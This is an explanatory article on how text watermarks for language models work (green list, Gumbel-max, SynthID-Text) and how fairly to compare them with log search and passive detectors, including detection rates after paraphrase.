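# Text watermarks compared with simple baselines

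## How does a text watermark work, and what are the simple alternatives?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words a language model writes. Anyone with the secret key can later test a text for the pattern and work out how likely it is that the model helped write it. The pattern lies entirely in which words the model chooses where several would work, so it adds no characters or formatting.

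The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the first public account of such a scheme in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, argued that most harmful uses of a text model depend on hiding the model's involvement, as when a student hands in a generated essay or a propagandist floods blogs with generated comments. Two months later a group at the University of Maryland published a different design, the green list, and in 2024 Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text, the watermark in its Gemini chatbots.

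There are simpler ways to find out whether a machine wrote a text. The company that runs the model (the provider) can save everything the model writes and search it for the text. A teacher or an editor can run a detector that judges the text by its style, without the provider's help. A provider that wants a watermark can also use a much simpler one than most published designs. A published watermark should therefore be judged by what it adds to these methods, especially after someone has edited, paraphrased or translated the text.

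### Picking the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A token k with logit l_k gets the probability

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i).

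The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a slightly different answer each time.

The number of tokens likely to be drawn varies a lot from one position to the next. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, contrasts two prompts. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Berlin". When the next word is a second adjective for today's cold weather, "grey" and "overcast" are both likely, and few readers mind which one appears. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero bits when one token is certain, one bit when two tokens are equally likely, and more when the probability is spread over many.

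A watermark can steer the choice of the next token only where there is entropy. If nearly every writer, human or machine, would continue a sentence the same way, the continuation is no evidence of who wrote it, and pushing the model off the obvious token would spoil the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia", where only "Mathematica" can follow. Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, since nearly all the words are the customer's own and only the corrections can carry the mark. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the mark than most writing, but Aaronson, replying to a reader in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, said that most code should have plenty of entropy in its variable names, its spacing and the many valid ways of solving each small problem.

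How easily a watermark can be detected depends on the model as well as the subject. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can narrow the choice further. Detection rates from a small model without such training may therefore overstate how well a watermark works.

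### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that marks text by favouring part of the vocabulary at each position. The method uses a secret key and writes each token in four steps.

1. Feed the last h tokens and the key into a pseudorandom function. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, but the same tokens and the same key always give the same output. The number h is the context width.
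2. Use that output as the seed for a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply softmax and draw the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, while every other token is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore has much more effect when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain. A cruder version in the same paper bans red tokens outright, which fails when only one token fits. For example, it may forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

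Detection needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. At each position the detector takes the preceding h tokens, rebuilds the green list and checks whether the token that actually follows is on it. In text by someone who knows nothing of the lists, each token is green with probability γ. Among T tokens the number of green ones, s, then has mean γT and variance γ(1 − γ)T, and the detector reports how many standard deviations the count lies above that mean:

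z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would have 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should pass about 3 times in 100,000, so 90 green tokens are more than enough to flag the text. If someone then rewrites the text so that only 62 of its 200 tokens are green, z falls to about 2.0. Roughly one unmarked text in forty would score at least that high, so the result is too weak to justify accusing anyone.

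The rewritten text still holds more green tokens than it should, however, and a longer sample would bring the excess out. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), the test reaches a given z at a length of

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ),

a formula that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, use to argue that rewriting mostly raises the amount of text a detector needs. In the example ε is 0.24, and z would reach 4 after about 830 tokens. Because ε enters as a square, an edit that halves the excess quadruples the length. For an essay of several pages that may be no obstacle. For a product review it is fatal.

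The method works well on unedited text. In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, continue about 500 news-like texts for some 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.25 and a detection threshold of z = 4, the detector found 99.4% of the continuations at δ = 2 and 72.9% at δ = 1. It flagged none of the human texts in either run. The continuations it missed were mostly low-entropy passages. One of them, which scored −1.1, was a footballer's interview that the model had evidently memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

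The z-score treats tokens as independent, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time, so a human text that keeps using a word pair that happens to score well could look watermarked. The paper's main remedy is to count each repeated pair only once. If the context width h is 1, an outsider who collects enough output can learn the lists by counting which words follow which. A wider context makes this impractical, but each changed token then disturbs more of the watermark because it also changes the lists for the next h positions.

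### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list alters the model's probabilities, and a large δ can make the text worse. A second family of watermarks keeps the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to pick each token. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of throwing a die. The moves are effectively random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the game afterwards.

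Aaronson's scheme, now usually called the Gumbel-max watermark, was the first of this family. Aaronson stated the rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token i, a pseudorandom function of the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate gives a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software then outputs the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for token i. The table below uses the probabilities from a four-word example of Raschka's, with made-up values of r.

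| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The watermark selects "overcast." "Cloudy" has the highest r, but because its probability is low, its r is raised to the power of 20, which gives a small number unless r is very close to 1.

To anyone without the key, each token still appears with exactly its original probability, p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, so each token is chosen with probability p.

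The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), without using the prompt or the model's probabilities. In unmarked text r is uniform on [0, 1] (*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, 2026), so each token adds 1 on average. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. A token chosen from two equally likely ones adds 1.5 on average, and one chosen from four adds about 2.1. A forced token, which had no alternative, adds 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. Over 200 tokens, an unmarked text therefore scores around 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, while a marked text in which every token was chosen from two equally likely ones would score around 300. Real marked text mixes open and forced choices, so it scores in between.

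Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the average entropy and only with the logarithm of the confidence required. Halving the entropy quadruples the length needed, while making errors ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of tokens. A prototype at OpenAI gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens. Others have since looked for scores that extract more evidence from the same text. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026), for example, keeps Aaronson's sampling rule and proposes a test that is more efficient in theory. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) notes that many studies use Aaronson's original method as their baseline.

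SynthID-Text replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. It computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, and uses that seed to define m functions, g_1 to g_m, which each assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate in each pair with the higher g_1 value advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round uses g_2, and so on until one token remains.

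Raschka works through an example with three rounds and eight candidates: "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. The functions g_1, g_2 and g_3 give "grey" the values 1, 0, 1; "overcast" 0, 1, 0; "gloomy" 0, 0, 1; and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0. In the first round, which uses g_1, "cloudy" ties with "grey" and wins the coin toss, "grey" beats "overcast", "overcast" ties with "gloomy" and wins the toss, and the last pair is "grey" against "grey". In the second round, which uses g_2, "grey" ties with "cloudy" and wins the toss, and "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" on g_3, so the model writes "grey".

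The detector computes the g-values of every token in the text and takes their mean over all T tokens and all m functions:

score = (1/mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t),

where x_t is the token at position t and r_t the seed there. Unmarked text averages 0.5, since each value is a fair coin toss. Marked text averages more, because winning a match favours a 1.

A single round shows why this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Let G be the total probability of all tokens with a 1. A match between two candidates multiplies the probability of each token with a 1 by 2 − G and that of every other token by 1 − G. If two words are equally likely and only one has a 1, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. Another context is just as likely to favour the other word, and averaged over all seeds, the factor for every token is exactly one. Matches among more than two candidates give a stronger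 watermark but no longer preserve the model's probabilities on average.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds contribute less. The researchers turn the watermark off wherever the last four tokens have already appeared in the response, because reusing the same seed would bias the text the same way again and could cause a loop. In their own comparison, SynthID-Text detected more texts than the Gumbel-max rule at equal length, though the difference was small when entropy was high. A live test on about 20 million Gemini responses found no significant difference in users' ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Anthropic uses a version of the method in Claude. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), it has not disclosed the parameters.

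A third family, semantic watermarks, ties the mark to the meaning of a passage instead of its individual tokens, and is meant to survive rewording.

### The simple alternatives

Log search, which the papers call retrieval, doesn't require a pattern in the text. The provider stores every output, and anyone who wants to check a text submits it to learn whether the log contains a close match. This leaves generation unchanged, but the provider has to keep a complete record of what the model has written for every customer and run a search service on it. The search has to find partial and approximate matches, because people may copy one paragraph out of three and change a few words. Log search can also wrongly flag text that a person wrote without the model, as Aaronson pointed out in the 2022 lecture. If the model has ever listed the first hundred prime numbers, for example, the log reports a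 match for anyone who writes the same list. A watermark would miss that list even when the model wrote it, because the text leaves no free choices to mark.

Passive detectors need no key or stored outputs, and they generally work without the model provider's cooperation. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others look for statistical oddities. DetectGPT, for instance, relies on the observation that a model usually assigns its own text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say in their second paper that the more advanced statistical detectors ideally need access to the model's parameters, which commercial providers seldom give. Passive detectors can also pick up a model's habits, such as the fondness Anthropic mentions for the word "quietly" and for sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Such habits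 don't prove that a model wrote the text. Dathathri and colleagues warn that passive detectors can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and raise more false alarms for some groups of writers, such as non-native speakers. Aaronson argued on AXRP that detection should get harder over time, because language models are designed to predict what a human would write.

The simplest watermark uses a green list that never changes. Zhao and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 paper, and *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a simplification of the original scheme. The provider splits the vocabulary once, adds δ to the same green tokens at every position, and tests their count with the same z-score. The context width is zero. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the green list itself as the secret key. Like any watermark, the method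 requires the provider to change the sampling step and keep a key. Its advantage is that editing a token can change only that token's colour, since no other position depends on it. But the model then favours the same words everywhere, and in the AXRP interview Aaronson agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that this is the drawback of having no context. An observer might notice the preference. Also, if "the" happens to be green, all English text scores slightly higher, including text written by people, so the plain z-score overstates the evidence. However, *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) finds that, for its own related scheme, one green list can serve for all tokens as long as the user does not have the key.

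### Measuring a detector

Each of these methods gives a text a number, whether a z-score, a similarity to the closest stored output or a classifier's estimate. The operator sets a threshold and flags every text above it. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays will wrongly flag about 100.

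Raising the detection threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, one of the weakest settings that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried on OPT-1.3B, raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 cut the true positive rate from 76.7% to 50.4%. A true positive rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Dathathri and colleagues report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

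Many papers report a single number, the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

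## What makes a comparison with a baseline fair?

A detector with an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, may still miss half of machine-written texts if its operator allows only 1% false positives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report much of their comparison between watermarks and other detectors as AUC, so readers need some way to convert it into rates of correct and false alarms.

### From AUC to false alarms

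Suppose the scores of human texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of machine-written texts follow the same curve shifted up by d. Draw one text of each kind. The difference between their scores is normal with mean d and variance 2, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.95 requires d/√2 = 1.645, so d is 2.33. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the operator must also put the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of human texts score higher than that. The threshold then sits at the mean of the machine scores, and half of the machine-written texts fall below it. For any other threshold t, the true positive rate is Φ(d − t).

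| AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

AUC barely reflects performance at low false positive rates because they occupy so little of the curve. The region below 1% is a strip 0.01 wide, so a detector that found every machine-written text there would gain at most 0.01 in AUC over one that found none. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUC in which the weight halves with every five percentage points of false positives, but a false positive rate of 10% still counts a quarter as much as a rate of zero. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) instead fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the true positive rate. They add that even 1% is probably too high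 in practice.

Real scores may not be normal or equally spread. For example, paraphrasing may leave much of a watermark in some texts and almost none in others, which widens the distribution of machine scores. If both distributions are normal but the machine one is twice as wide as the human one, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 has 61% true positives at 1% false positives. At that false positive rate, it beats a detector with equal spreads and an AUC of 0.95, so ranking the two by AUC would put the wrong one first.

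Published results fall both above and below the table's values. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) mentions a passive detector with an AUC of 0.89 that found under 20% of machine texts at 1% false positives, compared with the formula's 28%. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an AUC of 91.2% and a true positive rate of 64% for its detector after eight rounds of paraphrase. If both figures describe the same runs, the formula's 34% is far too low.

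The harm from false alarms also depends on how many human texts the detector reads. Suppose a university has 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human essays. With the AUC of 0.95 from the table, it also catches 250 machine-written ones, so more than a quarter of the students whose essays it flags are innocent. At a rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about one essay but catches only 41 machine-written ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch 416 at the 1% rate and 167 at the 0.01% rate.

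When watermarked text is rare, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, consider a million documents of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. A detector with 90% true positives and 0.1% false positives would raise about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones. They also warn that when a provider has many keys, an unwatermarked text has more chances to match one. With 1,000 independent keys, each tested at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 1% of human texts would match at least one key.

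### The same texts, lengths and rewriters

To show that a watermark beats a baseline, an experimenter has to test both on the same texts, at the same length, after the same rewriting and at the same false positive rate. Otherwise one detector may have had an easier task. The experimenter also has to report how much the watermark lowers text quality.

A watermark changes what the model writes, so watermarked and unwatermarked texts can never match word for word. The closest match comes from giving the same model the same prompts with and without the watermark, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did when they compared watermarks with log search. Their mixed texts were less well matched, because they placed watermarked passages among human writing but placed the passages for log search among other machine output from the same prompt. They think this probably favoured log search.

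Length matters because a watermark's z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Machine paraphrase tends to shorten a text, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw one model cut long passages by more than half in some cases. Halving the length lowers a z-score of 5 to 3.5, even if the share of green tokens stays the same. Krishna and colleagues remove this effect by cutting the human text, the original output and the paraphrase to the length of the shortest. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) likewise matches its reference texts to the length of the text under test. Equal lengths isolate the effect of rewording, but in practice the detector also loses the tokens the paraphraser dropped, so the result on uncut texts is useful too.

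A difference in length between human and machine texts can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In tests by Tufts and colleagues, human-written scientific abstracts averaged 2,082 tokens and machine-written ones 428. They acknowledge that longer human texts are easier to recognise as human, which probably raises the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

A fair comparison also applies the same amount of rewriting to every method. Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphrase model with separate controls for how much it changes the wording and how much it reorders the content, and the same watermark can look robust at one setting and weak at another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the same moderate setting for every detector. Two papers that both report "detection after paraphrase" may have tested very different amounts of rewriting.

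The precision of a fixed false positive rate depends on how many human-written texts are used to set the threshold. With 500 texts, the five highest scores determine the 1% threshold. Krishna and colleagues used about 3,000 prompts for one of their tasks. They checked the threshold by setting it on a random half of the human-written texts and measuring the false positive rate on the other half, which was between 0.8% and 1.2%.

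### Controls for rewritten text

A detector may flag a machine paraphrase because it detects traces of the original text or because it responds to the paraphraser's style. To tell these apart, an experimenter can have the same paraphraser rewrite human text and count how often the detector flags the result. A watermark detector should flag it no more often than human text that has not been paraphrased, provided the paraphraser does not add the same watermark. A log search should find no match. A passive detector may well flag the text because of the paraphraser's style.

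Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark that includes this control. They took 1,800 human texts, had four small open models write a text of their own for each source item, and then had the models rewrite both the human texts and their own. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on untouched human text, the two best passive detectors gave these results:

| Text | FastDetectGPT flags | Binoculars flags |
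| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by it | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a human, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Whether the last row shows successes or mistakes depends on the question. Perrone and Romano treat it as a loss of detection, which makes sense for a teacher who forbids any machine rewriting. If the question is whether a model's own text remains recognisable after paraphrase, the same 30.8% are false alarms, far above the nominal rate of 1%. Kirchenbauer et al. and Krishna et al. both used human text that nobody had rewritten as their negative examples, so their figures for passive detectors can't show whether the detectors recognised the original model or the paraphraser.

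Unwatermarked output from the same model is another useful control. *QuantileMark* (2026) adds it because its detector uses the model itself, so an ordinary difference between human and machine prose could affect the score. If the detector can distinguish watermarked output from this control, it is responding to the mark.

The experimenter also has to check that the rewriting kept the meaning, because a missed detection matters much less if it didn't. One common measure, P-SP, turns each text into an average of learned vectors for its parts and compares the two averages. Krishna and colleagues found that two human translations of the same passage score 0.76 on average, while random paragraphs from the same book score 0.09. They count the meaning as kept when a paraphrase scores above 0.76. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite 0.7 as the mark of an expert paraphrase, so the cut-off varies between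 papers.

BERTScore, another common measure, matches each token with its closest counterpart in the other text, taking the surrounding words into account. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, report both. P-SP uses an average that ignores word order, so swapping a subject and object barely changes the score. Krishna and colleagues added human ratings, and they also use P-SP as one of their two methods of log search. If an experimenter kept only paraphrases with a high P-SP score, that search would be almost certain to look good, because it relies on the same score.

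### Checking the false positive rate on real text

Researchers can calculate a watermark's false positive rate from theory, but the calculation needs checking. For example, the figure of 3 in 100,000 for z = 4 comes from a normal distribution, but the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, a text needs at least 75 green tokens to cross the threshold, and the exact probability of that is about 6 in 100,000.

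Repetition can cause much larger errors. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each with ten different keys, giving a million results for each method and context width. Earlier checks used only about 500 human texts, and even if none of 500 texts raises a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

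The measured false positive rates of the z-test were much higher than the theoretical ones. One unmarked text, which contained a long run of repeated formatting characters, got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ from a green list with a context width of 2. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least that high. A wider context brought the rates closer to theory, but reliable p-values would have required a width well above 8, which makes a watermark easy to disrupt by editing.

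To fix the problem, Fernandez and colleagues replaced the z-test with exact tests, using a binomial distribution for the green list and a gamma distribution for the Gumbel-max watermark. They also counted each combination of context and token only once, a remedy for repeated text from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The measured rates then matched the theory, except that watermarks with a context width of zero still gave slightly too many false positives. Counting combinations once also discards a good deal of the evidence in a long text when the green list is fixed. A fixed list uses no context, so the detector counts a token such as "the" only once, however often it occurs.

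With these corrections, detectors can achieve very low error rates. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used an exact binomial test and counted each combination once. With the false positive rate set at one in 100,000, it found six false positives in a million unmarked texts, where about ten would be expected. *TextSeal* (2026) checked its detector on a million Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia is only one kind of writing, however, and *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) calibrated its threshold on four sources of unmarked text.

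Passive detectors have no comparable theory, so their thresholds depend entirely on such checks. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a table from the RAID benchmark in which the same threshold of 0.5 gives three detectors very different false positive rates: 0% for Binoculars, 3.5% for RADAR and 99.3% for GLTR.

### Giving each baseline its best chance

A fair test of log search needs a realistic database. Log search scores a text by its similarity to the closest stored output, so each additional output makes it more likely that a human text will closely match one. Searching a few thousand outputs is too easy a test for a service that may answer millions of queries a day. Krishna and colleagues tried databases of 3,000 to 15 million outputs. One database pooled three models' answers to the same prompts, which makes the search harder because those answers resemble one another.

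For a fair comparison, a passive detector must be current and suit the model under test. At a 1% false positive rate and before any paraphrasing, DetectGPT, which dates from early 2023, detected 70.3% of texts by GPT2-XL but only 14.3% of those by the larger OPT-13B. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not explain why DetectGPT did so badly on text from LLaMA, and suggested that it might need more careful tuning. Beating DetectGPT on recent output therefore does not show that a watermark beats passive detection in general. The test texts should also be new to the detector. Tufts and colleagues chose datasets and models that had not been used to train or previously evaluate any of their seven detectors.

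The plainest watermark and its rival should be compared at settings that harm the text equally. Using the same strength, δ, for both doesn't guarantee this. Fernandez and colleagues tested green-list watermarks at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. With δ = 3, they detected 77% of texts when the context width was 1 and 58% when it was zero, which keeps the green list fixed. But the fixed list also moved the text further from the model's unmarked output. When they raised δ to 4 for the context width of 1, the two schemes distorted the text about equally, and that scheme's detection rate rose to 88%, compared with 58% for the fixed list.

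*WaterBench* (2023) adjusts each watermark to the same chosen detection strength, then compares text quality. *MarkTune* (2025) varies δ from 0.6 to 1.5 and compares detection and quality along the resulting curve.

There is less agreement on how to measure quality. For text completion, *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists fourteen schemes tested with perplexity and one with P-SP. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and repetitive text can score well on it. Fernandez and colleagues instead tested the model's usefulness on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual questions. A green list with a context width of 1 lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 20.5 to 19.1, while the Gumbel-max watermark left it at 20.5. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) complain in *SoK* that there is no standard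 measure of such losses. Log search and passive detectors don't change the model's text, so any loss in quality counts only against the watermark.

No one seems to have published a count of how often watermark papers run these baselines. Benchmarks tend to cover one kind of detector. Liang and colleagues compare ten watermarks with one another, including the fixed green list, while Perrone and Romano and Tufts and colleagues test only passive detectors. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) notes that the reviews it inspected overlook detection after subtle changes to a text, and Phan and colleagues find that papers don't fully report calibration.

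Testing methods under the same conditions can reverse an accepted result. Researchers had concluded from an earlier benchmark that the fixed green list was fragile because it ignores context. When Liang and colleagues tested it alongside other watermarks at a 1% false positive rate, it was among the most robust to paraphrase.

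## Does a watermark find rewritten text better than a search of stored outputs?

When a machine paraphrases a whole text, log search detects it at least as often as the green-list watermark does, and in one test it did so nearly twice as often. Two groups reported this in 2023, including the one that invented the green list. That group also found that the watermark works better than log search on documents that are only partly machine-written, and argued that the watermark benefits more from longer texts. However, that group tested a basic version of log search, and both groups used models that are now several generations old.

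### How the search works

Krishna and colleagues proposed log search in March 2023. Their method has four steps.

1. The provider stores every output of its model.
2. It indexes each output, either by its words or by its meaning.
3. When someone submits a text, the system finds the stored output that is most similar.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports that the model wrote the text.

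The word index uses BM25, a ranking formula that dates from the 1990s. BM25 scores a stored output by the words it shares with the submitted text, counts a rare word for more than a common one, and ignores word order. Longer texts collect higher BM25 scores, so one threshold wouldn't suit them all. Krishna and colleagues therefore use BM25 only to pick the best match, and then measure how much the two texts overlap:

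overlap = 2k / (n + m),

where n and m are the lengths of the two texts and k is the number of words they have in common. An exact copy scores 1. A 150-word excerpt from a 300-word output scores only 0.67, even if nobody has changed a word of it.

The meaning index uses P-SP, the same measure that researchers use to check whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning. It turns each text into a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the submitted text's vector y′ and the closest stored vector y_i:

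score = max_i (y′ · y_i) / (|y′| |y_i|).

Both indexes depend on the paraphrase keeping the content. For example, one passage in the paper describes damage to the warship HMS New Zealand. Its paraphrase changes "splinters" to "fragments" and restructures the sentences, but keeps the ship's name, the shrapnel, the twenty-five shells, the masts and the rigging. Few other texts in the log would contain all of these.

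Paraphrasing weakens a green-list watermark more than it weakens a BM25 search of stored outputs. With a context width of 1, a token's colour depends on the token before it, so the watermark survives only where two neighbouring tokens stay together. If a paraphrase keeps each word with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it keeps on average 60% of the words that BM25 can match but only 36% of the neighbouring pairs.

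### The first comparison

To test detectors, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphrase model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on English translations of foreign novels, since two translators' versions of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. DIPPER rewrites several sentences together, while most earlier paraphrase models worked one sentence at a time. It can merge or split sentences, and it takes account of the text around them.

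Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of the paraphraser's outputs with the originals. They rated 81% as equivalent or nearly equivalent in meaning, and 70% of those with the strongest change of wording. None of the 60 came from the settings that also reorder the content, so only P-SP scores show that the strongest setting keeps the meaning. In the main experiment, 93% to 98% of the paraphrases at that setting passed on P-SP.

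For that experiment, GPT2-XL from 2019, OPT-13B from 2022 and a version of GPT-3.5 answered 3,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their answers were about 300 tokens long. The longest human answer to each question served as the human text. The test is demanding because the human and machine texts address the same questions. The table gives the share of the models' answers that each method found after the strongest paraphrase, at a false positive rate of 1%.

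| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-list watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
| BM25, 3,000 outputs of the same model | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| BM25, 9,000 outputs of all three models | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| BM25, 3,000 outputs plus 43,000 other chatbot answers | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| P-SP, 3,000 outputs of the same model | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
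| P-SP, 9,000 outputs of all three models | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |

Before paraphrasing, every method in the table found all the answers. The choice of method still hardly mattered after the lightest paraphrase, when the watermark found 98.9% of GPT2-XL's answers. When DIPPER changed the wording heavily but not the order, the watermark found 71.1%, compared with 99.2% for BM25.

BM25 did better than P-SP throughout the table, and the gap widened when the log held all three models' answers to each question. Those answers have similar meanings and therefore similar P-SP vectors, but they use different words, which is what BM25 compares.

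The watermark's settings may have affected its result. Krishna and colleagues used the default at the time, a green list containing half the vocabulary, while later tests by the watermark's inventors used a list containing a quarter. With δ = 2, the smaller list gives a stronger signal where very many words would fit and a slightly weaker one where only two would. Using it could have narrowed the gap of more than 40 points on open-ended text, but probably would not have closed it.

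In a second experiment, the models continued Wikipedia articles. After the strongest paraphrase, BM25 found 98.0% of GPT2-XL's texts and 95.3% of OPT-13B's, while the watermark detected 57.2% and 52.8%. Log search's only bad result was on GPT-3.5's texts, of which BM25 found 37.4% and P-SP found 49.5%.

GPT-3.5 may have learned the articles in training. If its continuation resembles the real one, the human text also matches the log closely, and the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. The results from putting all three models' outputs into one log fit this explanation. The rate for GPT2-XL fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, as it would if human articles now matched GPT-3.5's versions of them, while the rate for GPT-3.5 stayed at 37.4%. Newer models have learned far more of the content of reference works, so log search may be weakest on factual writing about well-documented subjects.

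### What happens as the log grows

False positives become more likely as the log grows. Suppose that a human text exceeds the threshold against a randomly chosen output with probability q. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that it does so against at least one of N outputs is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ Nq,

as long as Nq is small. To keep the false positive rate at 1% with 15 million outputs, q can be at most about 7 in 10 billion. With 15 billion outputs it has to be a thousand times smaller. The provider must therefore keep raising the threshold, and more of the looser paraphrases fall below it. A watermark with a single key avoids this problem, because the chance that a human text scores highly doesn't depend on how much the model has written.

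Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of log size using two collections of 15 million outputs each. Both came from versions of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, one trained further on books and the other on Wikipedia. They paraphrased 2,000 outputs and searched the logs for the originals. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% on Wikipedia.

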